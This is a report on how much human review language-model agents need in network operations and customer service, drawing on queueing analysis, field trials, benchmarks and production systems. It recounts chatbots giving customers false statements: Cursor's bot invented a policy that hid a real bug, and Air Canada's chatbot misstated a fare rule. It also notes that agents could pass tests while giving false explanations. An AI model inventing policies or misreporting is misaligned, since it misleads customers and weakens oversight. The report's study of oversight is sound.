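Here ρ is the share of the team's time spent on reviews, v is the standard deviation of the review time divided by its mean, and m is the average time the whole team needs per proposal. Keeping seven reviewers on duty around the clock takes 21 shifts a day. With 2,000 changes a day, they are busy 99% of the time, and if v is 1, a proposal waits about an hour and a half. An eighth reviewer on duty cuts the wait to about four minutes. Proposals on a real network would wait longer because faults set off many alarms at once, whereas the calculation assumes that proposals arrive independently.

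A delay of an hour and a half may not matter for a planned change but would be disastrous for a repair. If urgent repairs go to the front of the queue, most of the delay falls on changes for which w is close to zero.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that congestion changes which drafts a reviewer should check. In their theoretical model, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds

θ/(κK)

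where θ is the cost of a reviewer's time to everyone waiting in the queue, κ is how quickly review reduces the risk, and K is the cost of an error that escapes. In one example, they make risky drafts more common. The queue gets longer, θ rises, and the threshold goes up from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers would then pass a draft with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, just when such drafts are most frequent. A large network fault could have the same effect, since it produces many unfamiliar proposals at once. But the threshold falls as K rises, so a change to a core router would still deserve review while small changes went through.

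Errors that reviewers miss also create repair work for the same people. In another of their examples, a task takes an hour by hand. Reviewing the AI's draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain a hidden error that takes over two hours to repair later. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. Tasks therefore wait longer than they would under manual work, unless the manual team would be busy more than about three-quarters of the time. An agent that drafts changes quickly can still slow a control room down if its rare failures are hard to trace.

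*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes that the system tolerate a higher error rate when reviewers are busy, so that it sends them fewer cases. This limits the queue but makes the operator's risk depend on staffing. A network operator could instead hold low-urgency proposals until a reviewer is available.

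A model needs fewer reviewers if it can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. One needed human review of 39.2% of its cases to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed review of 29.6%. At 2,000 changes a day, the lower review rate would save 192 reviews a day, or two shifts of work.

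### Where to check a long task

Many network jobs have a dozen steps or more, and a person could check after every step, only at the end, or somewhere in between. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used expected benefits to decide when an assistant should act and when it should ask, but its method treats one decision at a time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to sequences in which one mistake spoils the later steps.

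Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking hotels and editing images. The participants usually checked whether the result was right, looked through the steps to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then calculated which checkpoints give the lowest expected total time, based on how long each stage takes and the agent's chance of getting each step right.

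If each step of a 12-step task is right 91% of the time, all 12 succeed in only about 32% of runs. If step two is wrong, the agent has to redo 11 steps when a person checks only at the end, but only three when a person checks after step four.

The main experiment had 48 participants and a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with the calculated checkpoints. The checkpoints cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Almost all of the gain came from early errors, where the checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late.

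Zhou and colleagues planted an error in every run behind these averages. In a run without errors, extra checks only add time, so a more reliable agent would gain less from them. By their calculation, a 16-step task should have a check after nearly every step if each step is right 70% of the time or less, but only one check, at the end, if each step is right 99% of the time. The experiment also had no condition without human checks, so it can't show whether review is worthwhile at all.

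The calculation counted only time. That suits an agent that drafts a candidate configuration, where an early mistake wastes minutes and harms nobody. If the agent applies each step to a live network, redoing the steps does not make up for the service customers have already lost. An engineer should then check any step that is hard to reverse before the agent takes it, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for such actions. For the failing link, an engineer could confirm the diagnosis and the state of the other path before the agent drafts the reroute. This would catch the outdated measurement while it was still easy to correct.

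### An experiment that leaves the trade-off untested

Wang and colleagues directly compared human-guided and autonomous models at choosing sites for base stations in 25 areas from an urban planning dataset. In each area, a method had to cover at least 90% of the traffic in places with weak signal and keep stations a minimum distance apart, while spending as little as possible. A large station cost 10 units and a small one cost 1.

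In the human-guided version, a person wrote the prompts, ran the model's code and told the model what to fix, for up to ten rounds. One autonomous version gave all this work to a single agent, and another divided it among four. The table also shows two conventional optimisation methods.

| Method | Average cost | Traffic covered |
|---|---|---|
| Model guided by a person | 46 | 93.85% |
| One autonomous agent | 25 | 94.63% |
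| Four cooperating agents | 26 | 93.75% |
| Simulated annealing | 49 | 96.93% |
| Particle swarm optimisation | 105 | 98.49% |

The autonomous agents achieved about the same coverage as the human-guided model for little more than half the cost. This result is weak evidence about the value of review, because the person in the experiment helped the model write and debug a program rather than deciding whether to approve a finished plan. Software could also check every plan against exact limits on coverage and distance, which exposes many of the errors that hallucinations cause. Wang and colleagues don't explain why human guidance led to more expensive plans.

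The paper also does not report how long the human-guided version took, because the time varied with the person. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much human involvement reduced efficiency. The experiment put no live network at risk either, so it measures neither side of the trade-off between efficiency and safety.

Choosing base-station sites is a good case for review under the cost rule. A mast takes months to plan and build, so a day's wait for review matters little, and a badly placed mast is expensive to move. The autonomous agents' better results are a reason to let them draft the plan, but an engineer can still approve it.

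### What operators report saving

By one estimate, autonomy could save 300,000 to 500,000 hours of labour a year in a network with 60 million subscribers. Mpirical, a telecoms training company, attributes this estimate to TM Forum in its article *Who's Watching the Network?*. The figure comes from *DarkNOC*, a TM Forum web page about a 2024 demonstration project by AT&T, BT, Saudi Telecom Company and several technology suppliers. The page gives it "as an example" of the hours that "can be saved" in a typical network, without any measurement or method. In TM Forum's *How to automate network operations centers through AI*, a BT manager on the project said only that the change "should translate" into shorter repair times.

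Reviewing 2,000 changes a day at five minutes each would take about 61,000 hours a year, or 12% to 20% of the projected saving. If the review time and the saving were both realistic for the same network, the operator could review every change and keep most of the saving.

Other demonstration projects report more specific gains. TM Forum's *Multi-agent collaboration and digital twins are the route to O&M transformation* describes one that cut the time to handle a complaint from 15–20 hours to four, shortened repair time by 15%, and saved staff 4,440 person-days a month. These are the project's own figures, and they suggest that faster paperwork shortens repairs much less. TM Forum's *From reactive operations to customer-aware autonomous networks* expects a much larger cut in repair time, 50% to 70%, but does not report one. TM Forum's *Agentic NOC* reports about 40% fewer incidents escalated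 to people. It says its energy saving of 15% to 20% was measured against real consumption, but does not say whether the incident figure was also measured.

Far EasTone, a Taiwanese operator, already uses agents in its daily work. Microsoft, which supplies the framework, reports that AI assists with nearly 60% of the work in Far EasTone's operations centre and carries out about 10,500 tasks a month. Agents answer staff queries in 16 seconds on average, and most maintenance actions finish within a minute. The tasks Microsoft lists include summarising incidents, closing tickets and notifying people by phone, so many need no authority to commit changes to the network. Even if an engineer spent five minutes reviewing every task, the reviews would fill fewer than four eight-hour shifts a day.

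None of these reports separates the time saved by the model's speed from the time saved by leaving out human approval. Suppose diagnosing a fault takes an hour, approving the repair takes ten minutes, and carrying it out takes twenty. If a model cuts the diagnosis to five minutes, the total falls from 90 minutes to 35 with approval and 25 without. A company that switched to full autonomy could truthfully report saving 65 minutes, but 55 of those would come from faster diagnosis, which a supervised model would also provide. An operator can separate the two savings just by logging when the model finished each proposal and when somebody approved it.

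## What has customer service shown about reviewing a model's answers?

Companies use language models to answer customers' questions far more often than to manage routers. Customer service therefore has large field trials of people working with a model, which network control lacks. It also has public cases in which nobody checked the model's answers. Companies use three main arrangements, which differ in who can stop an error.

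| Arrangement | Who can stop a wrong answer? | Who can stop a wrong action? |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts and an employee sends | The employee | The employee |
| The model answers and hands over hard cases | Only the customer, after reading it | The employee who makes the account change |
| The model answers and acts on accounts | Only the customer, after reading it | Software limits on what the model may do |

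A wrong action can harm a customer directly, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if the customer believes it and acts on it. How much harm a wrong action does depends on whether the company can undo it. A telephone company can usually bill a customer again after a mistaken refund, and it can reverse a plan change unless the old plan is no longer on sale. Replacing a SIM card is more dangerous because it moves the phone number to a new card. A fraudster who gets a model to replace a customer's card will receive the login codes that the customer's bank sends by text, and moving the number back will not recover any money the fraudster has stolen.

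### Employees who send the model's drafts

In the best-known study of drafting, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 technical-support staff whose employer gave them an assistant that suggested replies. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare staff who had the assistant with staff who did not yet have it. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that, in the 2023 version of the study, the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by about 14%. Newer and less skilled staff gained the most, and the most skilled gained little, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). One likely reason is that the assistant passed on the best staff's habits to everyone else.

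Issues per hour mainly measures speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues point out in *Generative AI in Action* (2026) that the study found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of issues resolved. Their own trial, at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, comes closer to measuring whether customers got the right help. It involved 5,940 employees with less than a year's experience, who answered questions by chat about refunds, exchanges and deliveries. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. An employee could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

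Employees used the suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats, so Ni and colleagues estimated both the effect of having the assistant and the effect of going from never using it to using it in every chat.

| Measure | Having the assistant | Using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer's rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
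| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returned with the same issue within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

Customers were happier with the service, but it did not solve their problems more often. About 38% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant could not change this rate because Alibaba kept the same rules on what staff could offer. A company that judged the assistant only by customers' ratings would have overestimated how much it helped.

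Repeat contact is an imperfect measure of accuracy because a customer who receives a plausible but false answer may not discover the error within three days. Neither study had experts mark the answers as right or wrong, so neither shows how many false statements the employees stopped.

The Alibaba trial does give a rough indication of whether employees catch wrong suggestions. For each chat, Ni and colleagues compared the type of problem in the model's suggestion with the type that the employee recorded at the end. Among employees who had the lowest ratings before the trial, the usage rate was 40.4% when the two matched and 37.0% when they did not. Among those with the highest ratings, the rates were 19.7% and 15.5%. The best-rated employees were somewhat more selective, using mismatched suggestions about a fifth less often than matching ones. A mismatch isn't always an error, because a customer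 may raise a new problem halfway through a chat. Still, the small gaps suggest that employees with a "send" button are not good at filtering out wrong suggestions.

Employees sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them. Over the four weeks, use of unchanged suggestions rose steadily while editing stayed flat. Employees may have learned to recognize good suggestions, or this may be automation bias.

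When employees used the assistant, customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief confirmation. Ni and colleagues see this as a sign that employees were leading the conversation. It also means that customers gave less of the information that could have contradicted a wrong diagnosis.

The employees with the highest ratings before the trial did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell by an estimated 0.28 points, and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. These employees spent more time in other chats and took longer to reply, so Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how they worked. The lowest-rated group gained an estimated 0.81 points.

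Those last two estimates may be too large. People who have an unusually bad month tend to do better the next month by luck alone. The lowest group's average rating rose by 0.80 points during the trial, and the estimate includes the whole rise as the assistant's effect, though some of it may have been luck. The direction of the result is still plausible, and a network operator could check whether drafts help its junior engineers more than its senior ones.

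Telephone companies also use models to draft and suggest answers for their staff. Verizon said in April 2025 that sales by its service staff had risen by nearly 40% since it gave them an assistant built on Google's Gemini. Sales don't measure whether the assistant's answers were right, and no telephone company seems to have published how often its assistant is wrong.

### Two answers that nobody checked

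In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied six days after the chat. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page stating this policy.

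In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a small claim as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

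Air Canada also pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This matters for any company that hopes customers will check its model's answers by following a link under each one. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

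Access to a person did not prevent the error. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the chat to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that they discussed the rule about applying after travel. A customer who believes an answer has no reason to check it. No Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading until Moffatt sent a screenshot nearly three months later.

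Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model, but the legal reasoning would still apply to one.

The error at Cursor, a programming tool, was certainly a hallucination. In April 2025, some users found that switching to another device logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek reported. Sam was a bot, and Cursor had no such policy. The user posted the reply online, and other users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, according to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025). Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

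The bot could not change anyone's account, but its answer still lost the company customers. A person who knew the product would have recognised that the policy was false. The reply also hid a real fault by describing the logouts as intended. A telephone company's assistant could do the same during an outage if it invented a reason for the lost signal and gave it to thousands of customers who asked.

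### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further than most in letting a model answer customers directly. It said its assistant did the work of 700 staff and had cut the average time to resolve a query from 11 minutes to two. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had reduced its staff from 5,000 to 3,800 and expected further cuts.

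In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). In Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), he conceded that the company "probably over indexed a little bit" on using AI to cut costs. Klarna began to hire freelance customer-service staff, though it still did not replace other employees who left. Siemiatkowski also said that customers should always be able to reach a person if they wanted one, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

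Klarna kept the assistant. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski told investors that it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, the assistant works around the clock in more than 25 markets, and customers whose problems it can't solve can ask for a person or a callback.

It isn't clear how much hallucination contributed to the change. A security executive whom Goldman quotes blamed complaints about the chatbot's hallucinations, but Siemiatkowski blamed cost-cutting. When Klarna announced the assistant's first results in February 2024, it said customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff and repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Those figures came more than a year before Siemiatkowski spoke of lower quality, so they can't show how far quality fell afterwards or whether it recovered.

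The people Klarna brought back also don't review the assistant's answers before customers see them. They take over when a customer asks. This helps a customer who is stuck or suspects a mistake, but it would not have helped Moffatt, who did not suspect one.

Some laws now require companies to let customers reach a person. Since June 2026, EU rules have let people who buy financial services online ask for a person when the seller uses tools such as chatbots. Spain passed a broader customer-service law in December 2025, which covers telephone companies and stops them from relying on automated answers alone. A right to reach a person does not require a company to check the answers its model has already given to customers who don't ask for one.

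### When the agent and the customer both have to act

Technical support is harder to automate than a question about refunds, because the customer has to do part of the repair. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of work. In its 114 telecom tasks, a customer has no service, no mobile data or no picture messages. The agent can read and change the customer's account, and the customer, played by a second language model, can read and change the settings on a simulated phone.

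Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data because the account does not allow roaming and the phone is in airplane mode. The agent can switch on roaming itself, but it then has to work out that something else is wrong, ask the customer to check the phone's status bar, and explain how to turn off airplane mode. The simulated customers vary in skill. One is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms and shares information only when asked. The agent cannot solve some tasks and should hand those customers to a person.

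In June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. When Barres and colleagues let the agent control the phone as well, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. The models could often find the repair but failed to get a customer to carry it out. With the customer involved, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved almost none of the tasks that needed more than seven actions.

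Those results are now history. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* gives a top score of 99.1%, which both JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 reached.

A score for single tries can hide unreliable behaviour, so Barres and colleagues ran every task four times and also reported a stricter measure, written pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of k tries at the same task. If the agent succeeded in s of n runs, the estimate for that task is

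C(s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. With three successes in four runs, the estimate is 3/4 for one try, 3/6 for two, 1/4 for three and zero for four.

Two agents can have the same score for one try but very different scores when all four tries must succeed. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. An agent with an even chance on every task also scores 50% for one try, but only about 6% for four (0.5⁴). The first agent is much easier to manage, because the company can find out which problems it solves and send the others to a person. The second might solve a problem in testing and fail with the next customer who has it. Counting a task as solved if any of the four tries succeeds would make the second agent look better, with a score of about 94%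 to the first agent's 50%.

Little of this gap remains at 99.1%. If every task had the same chance of success, the score for succeeding on all four tries would be about 96%. But Alibaba's site received about 400,000 requests a day for chats about orders, and a 0.9% failure rate at that volume would still mean 3,600 failed conversations a day.

The benchmark also does not test everything a telephone company needs to know. It counts a telecom task as solved if the phone and the account end up in the required state, so an agent could give the customer a false explanation and still pass. The simulated customers do not try to deceive the agent either, so a high score does not show that it would refuse a fraudster's request for a replacement SIM.

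### Checking a sample afterwards

Checking every reply before it goes out is seldom practical when a model answers customers directly. At one minute of review per chat, 400,000 chats a day would take more than 830 eight-hour shifts, and every customer would have to wait for the reviewer. Having the model draft replies for an employee avoids this delay only because the employee is already handling the conversation.

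A company can instead have people check a random sample of replies after the model has sent them. The sample size needed depends on the error rate and the precision the company wants, and very little on the total number of replies. If about 2% of replies are wrong, a sample of roughly 3,000 measures the error rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. At two minutes per reply, checking the sample takes about 100 hours, whether the model sent 100,000 replies or ten million.

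A random sample is slower to find a rare but serious error. If a model begins to invent a policy in one reply out of 1,000, a daily sample of 500 has a 39% chance of including such a reply on the first day and a 78% chance within three days. The company can find the error sooner by sampling more heavily from replies that mention refunds, contracts or security. It then has to weight the results, or the riskier replies will make the overall error rate look too high.

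The reviewer needs to see the written policy and the account record as well as the chat. Cursor's invented policy sounded reasonable, so a reviewer who read only the email might have approved it.

Customers' ratings are a poor substitute for reviewing a sample of the model's answers. Customers rated only about 15% of the chats in the Alibaba trial, and those who did may differ from the rest. Ratings also reflect only what customers know at the time. Moffatt would probably have given Air Canada's chatbot full marks on the day of the chat, before he learned that its advice was wrong. Klarna's survey is a little better because it has separate questions about whether the company solved the problem and whether the customer was satisfied, but a misinformed customer can answer yes to both.

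Reviewing answers after they are sent can't prevent the first mistake, but it can limit the damage. If reviewers had found the chatbot's mistake in a sample within a week, Air Canada could have searched its records for the same statement, written to everyone who had received it and corrected the chatbot. A correction comes too late for a customer who has already lost money after a fraudulent SIM replacement, so a company has to check the caller's identity before the model can order one.

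### What carries over to a network

The evidence on drafted replies applies best to network management. An engineer who receives a model's configuration is in much the same position as an employee who receives a suggested reply, and may also work faster without making fewer mistakes. An operator that tests such an assistant should therefore track faulty changes and repeated faults as well as repair times and engineers' opinions of it.

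Reviewing a sample of a model's answers, as customer service teams do, also works for network tasks that do no harm until somebody acts on the output, such as diagnoses, incident summaries and closed tickets. It is a poor safeguard for changes to the live network, because one wrong change to a core router can disconnect millions of people before anyone reviews the sample. A wrong customer service reply usually affects one customer, and a company can tolerate a few while it learns the model's error rate.

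Network operators have fewer changes to review than customer-service companies have replies. Reviewing 2,000 network changes a day would take about 21 shifts, which a large operator could afford. Operators therefore can't justify leaving router changes unchecked by pointing out that customer-service companies don't check most replies.

Customer service also has a check that a network lacks. A customer knows what the problem was and can object when the answer makes no sense. A router accepts any valid command, and the people a change affects notice it only if their service fails.

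An assistant's errors may not stay small if it can change customer accounts. If it misreads a new tariff rule and applies it to every customer who asks, thousands of accounts will be wrong before the first bills arrive. Limiting the number of plan changes or refunds per hour would contain this error, much as a staged rollout contains a faulty configuration.

Complaints can also expose a fault in the network. During the Optus outage, call-centre staff passed on none of the customers' reports of failed emergency calls. A model that treats each complaint as a problem with one phone would repeat that mistake on a larger scale. However, the model records every conversation as text, so software can count similar complaints by place and time and alert the network operations centre. Even a single report of a failed emergency call should go to a person at once.

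## How much authority do operators, standards and laws give models today?

Operators let language models read a great deal about their networks but change very little. A model may have authority to read data and answer questions, to propose an action, to apply a change after somebody approves it, or to apply changes alone within set limits. The most detailed accounts of models in live networks come from internet and cloud companies. ByteDance's system answers questions, Alibaba's ranks suspect devices, and Meta's carries out procedures that engineers have already approved.

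### Answering questions and ranking suspects

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs a chatbot that tells its staff whether the network is causing problems with their software. In *NetAssistant*, Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) sorted about 7,000 requests that network engineers had handled by hand. The largest group, 3,073, were for information, such as whether the network was healthy, and 2,196 were for configuration changes. The chatbot identifies which part of the network a question concerns and runs a diagnostic procedure that the engineers wrote in advance. If a question is too vague, it asks for details.

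NetAssistant's design limits what a hallucination can do, because engineers write the procedures. The chatbot can still misunderstand a request and choose the wrong data centre or procedure. The team thought software could handle most requests, with a person confirming dangerous operations. NetAssistant had been running for more than three years by April 2024, so its first version came before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues now describe it as a chatbot backed by a language model and put it at C0, the lowest grade on their scale of delegated authority.

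Alibaba Cloud's BiAn suggests which device caused a network failure. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical week fixed rules repair 2,377 anomalies in the company's network, and engineers handle the 202 that the rules can't fix. BiAn helps only with those 202. The monitoring system first picks six suspect devices. BiAn's agents then summarise each device's alerts, look for anomalies using the engineers' standard procedures, and consider how the devices connect and which alerts came first. Within 30 seconds they rank the suspects and give reasons, usually before the engineer on call has logged in. The engineer checks the evidence and chooses the repair.

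BiAn ranked the faulty device first in 95.5% of past incidents and among its top three in 99.3%. In high-risk incidents, it ranked the faulty device first less than 90% of the time. If BiAn isolated its top suspect without asking and maintained its average accuracy, it would isolate the wrong device about nine times a week, and its error rate would be highest in the most serious incidents. The team considers most repairs to the wrong device tolerable, but a few would not be. BiAn also ranks only six suspects, and at first the monitoring system left the faulty device off that list in up to 2% of incidents.

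Engineers who used BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average, and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. The comparison was between different engineers of similar experience, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. Alibaba's engineers need only about two more minutes to start the repair once they know the cause. Letting BiAn act alone would bring a modest gain, saving those two minutes and the time spent checking its answer, but it would cause nine wrong isolations a week.

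An operator's claim to have reached Level 4 on TM Forum's scale is not evidence that a language model has commit authority, unless the operator names the task and the software that acts. Alibaba's rule-based repairs, for example, would probably qualify as Level 4 for the faults they cover, because the system both chooses the repair and carries it out, but the language model in the same control room can't repair anything.

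### Changes that wait for approval

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (Ngo, Ngo et al., 2026) presents an application for 5G radio networks that cannot change any setting without an operator's approval. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads a batch of events from the base stations and can request logs and settings through restricted tools. After about five rounds at most, it must stop or present a proposal. Only a separate layer of software can make an approved change.

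The team tested the application on a university network with two indoor cells. A robot dog with a 5G camera walked between the cells, and its connection kept switching between them because the researchers had deliberately chosen bad handover settings. The model found the pattern in the logs and identified the settings as the cause. When the operator asked for better values, it recommended raising both the signal offset and the hysteresis (an extra margin) from 2 to 4 decibels, and the waiting time from 100 to 320 milliseconds. The operator replied "Approve", and the software applied the changes. Ngo and colleagues report that the robot's video clearly improved.

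A careful reviewer might first have asked why the model attributed the handovers to differences of less than 1 dB when the old settings should have required about 4 dB. Under the standard handover rule, a phone switches when the other cell is stronger by the offset plus the hysteresis for the whole waiting time. Another setting may explain the discrepancy, or the published dialogue, which is simplified, may contain an error. The new margin of 8 dB also means that a phone will stay on a fading cell for longer and may drop a call if its user is moving fast. With one planted fault and a known answer, the test shows that the approval step works as software, but it doesn't measure whether an operator would refuse a bad proposal.

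In other prototypes, the need for human review depends on the type of operation. Zhang and colleagues describe OSS-GPT, an experimental agent that plans requests to an operator's support systems. A person must validate any request that would create, update or delete part of a service.

### Acting alone within limits

Meta's Confucius has the most authority of the language-model systems that Zhang and colleagues rate. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs*, explain that it represents each job as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps with arrows showing which must come first and no path back to an earlier step. Such a plan can't send an agent into a loop, a problem that occurred in some of the router tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, Confucius has run in production for two years and supports more than 60 applications. It builds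 its plans from Meta's existing procedures and tools, and Meta's system verifies a plan before any step that could change the network.

Zhang and colleagues put Confucius at C2, the grade for systems that handle routine work alone and escalate unusual cases. They add that commit authority still lies outside the agent, which may carry out approved procedures without asking each time but can't authorize new ones.

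A customer can also give an agent authority without much thought. Alibaba Cloud's *NAPal*, an agent that helps customers manage and configure the networks they rent, inherits the permissions of the customer's account, however broad they are. Cui and colleagues suggest registering each agent as a separate user, with its own list of permitted devices and operations. This takes more work, but someone then has to decide what the agent needs.

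Telephone companies mostly describe independent action as a goal. In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026), Pearce reports that operators are deploying agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that letting them decide and act without people is a longer-term ambition. Philippe Ensarguet, a vice-president at the French operator Orange, describes a path from assisting people to recommending actions, then acting within defined boundaries, and finally coordinating work across parts of the network. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) adds that operators should earn trust and prove business value at each step. The Australian operator Telstra is working with Ericsson towards systems that plan, validate and execute changes, according to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026). Far EasTone already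 uses agents daily, but many of their tasks don't require control of the network.

### Where the evidence runs out

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence does not yet support giving language-model agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. They rate 15 systems and benchmarks in which a language model has a substantial role. Eight are at C0, six are at C1 (a person must approve each action), and only Confucius is at C2. Only three of the 15 (NetAssistant, BiAn and Confucius) have reports from production. They also rate Matryoshka, a production system that turns data-centre designs into switch configurations, at C1 to C2. It has that authority because of its explicit models and validation, and a language model plays little or no role.

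The survey warns that success at one task is not evidence of success at another. A system that diagnoses faults well may still be unfit to repair them. Zhang and colleagues want each study to state what the system is allowed to do and which checks surround it. They suggest testing agents by replaying past incidents, running them alongside the live network without letting them act, and injecting faults into a simulated copy. An agent allowed to change the network must also pass tests of its permissions, monitoring and rollback, and it may need retesting after a change to its model or instructions.

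*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* reaches a similar conclusion. Bilal, Crowcroft and three co-authors assembled 185 sources on networks and other computer operations, but only 13 evaluate a language-model system doing operational work.

| What the system may do | Systems | Tested in production or on an operational case | Tested in a controlled setting or early prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
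| Read only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagnose with tools | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Draft or apply limited changes | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Control the network in a closed loop, with independent assurance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evidence is scarcest for the systems that can draft or apply changes, where a mistake would do the most damage. Only one of these five systems has evidence from real operations, compared with six of the eight that only read or diagnose. None of the five was tested through the whole sequence of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback, and no study included an independent assessment of whether rollback worked.

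Thirteen systems are too few for precise conclusions. The two reviews also overlap (both discuss NetAssistant, for example), so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. Companies may have better unpublished evidence, but an operator deciding whether to trust a supplier's agent can't use it unless the supplier shares it.

### Tying authority to duties

Bilal and colleagues propose that each increase in authority should bring new duties. They call the arrangement an "operational assurance contract". It lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it can't bypass, the rules for rollout and rollback, and limits on time, cost and risk. In shortened form, the four levels are:

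| Role | Permitted tools | Main checks | Rollback and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Cite sources, remove sensitive data | Keep the evidence; nothing to roll back |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic tools | Cite tool output, stop and escalate when unsure | Record queries and rejected explanations |
| Planner and executor | Also draft changes and apply them through approved tools | Test policies and network rules before execution | Staged rollout, rollback plan, signed record, observation afterwards |
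| Closed-loop controller | Read continuously and act within a narrow range | Enforce the range, monitor continuously | Automatic rollback, signed log, regular audits |

This is a design proposal, and no system in the review has demonstrated all of it. It is most useful for finding out what is missing before an operator grants more authority. For example, an operator without tested rollback would stop at the second row, however accurate its diagnostic agents were.

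The review also suggests scoring the risk of each change and letting the agent proceed only if the change passes its policy and verification checks and the score stays below a threshold:

risk = α × blast + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Blast is the potential impact, novelty is how far the change departs from patterns known to be safe, and coverage is how much of the changed configuration the tests exercise. The operator chooses the three weights α, β and γ.

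Adding the terms can give strange results. Suppose each term runs from zero to one and has a weight of one third. A familiar, fully tested change to a core router that serves a whole country scores 0.33, while an untested new setting on an isolated laboratory router scores 0.67, although it can hardly harm anyone. Expected harm is a probability multiplied by a loss, so a sum can't represent it well. Using the novelty term could also repeat the mistake at Rogers, where an algorithm lowered the risk rating of a change because earlier ones had succeeded. A separate limit on blast radius would help with both problems, because an agent could then never change a core router alone, however many of its earlier changes had succeeded.

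### Policy in advance or review of each change

Nokia, which sells network equipment and automation software, wants people to focus on governance and approval rather than every routine decision. Oguz Sunay, its technology chief for AI and autonomous networks, described this approach in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*. An operator would authorise an agent for specific actions, and a governance layer would stop it from overriding wider service goals. Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa said an agent might, for example, be allowed to modify only one network slice (a virtual network with its own settings) or restart one software function, so that a bad repair stays contained.

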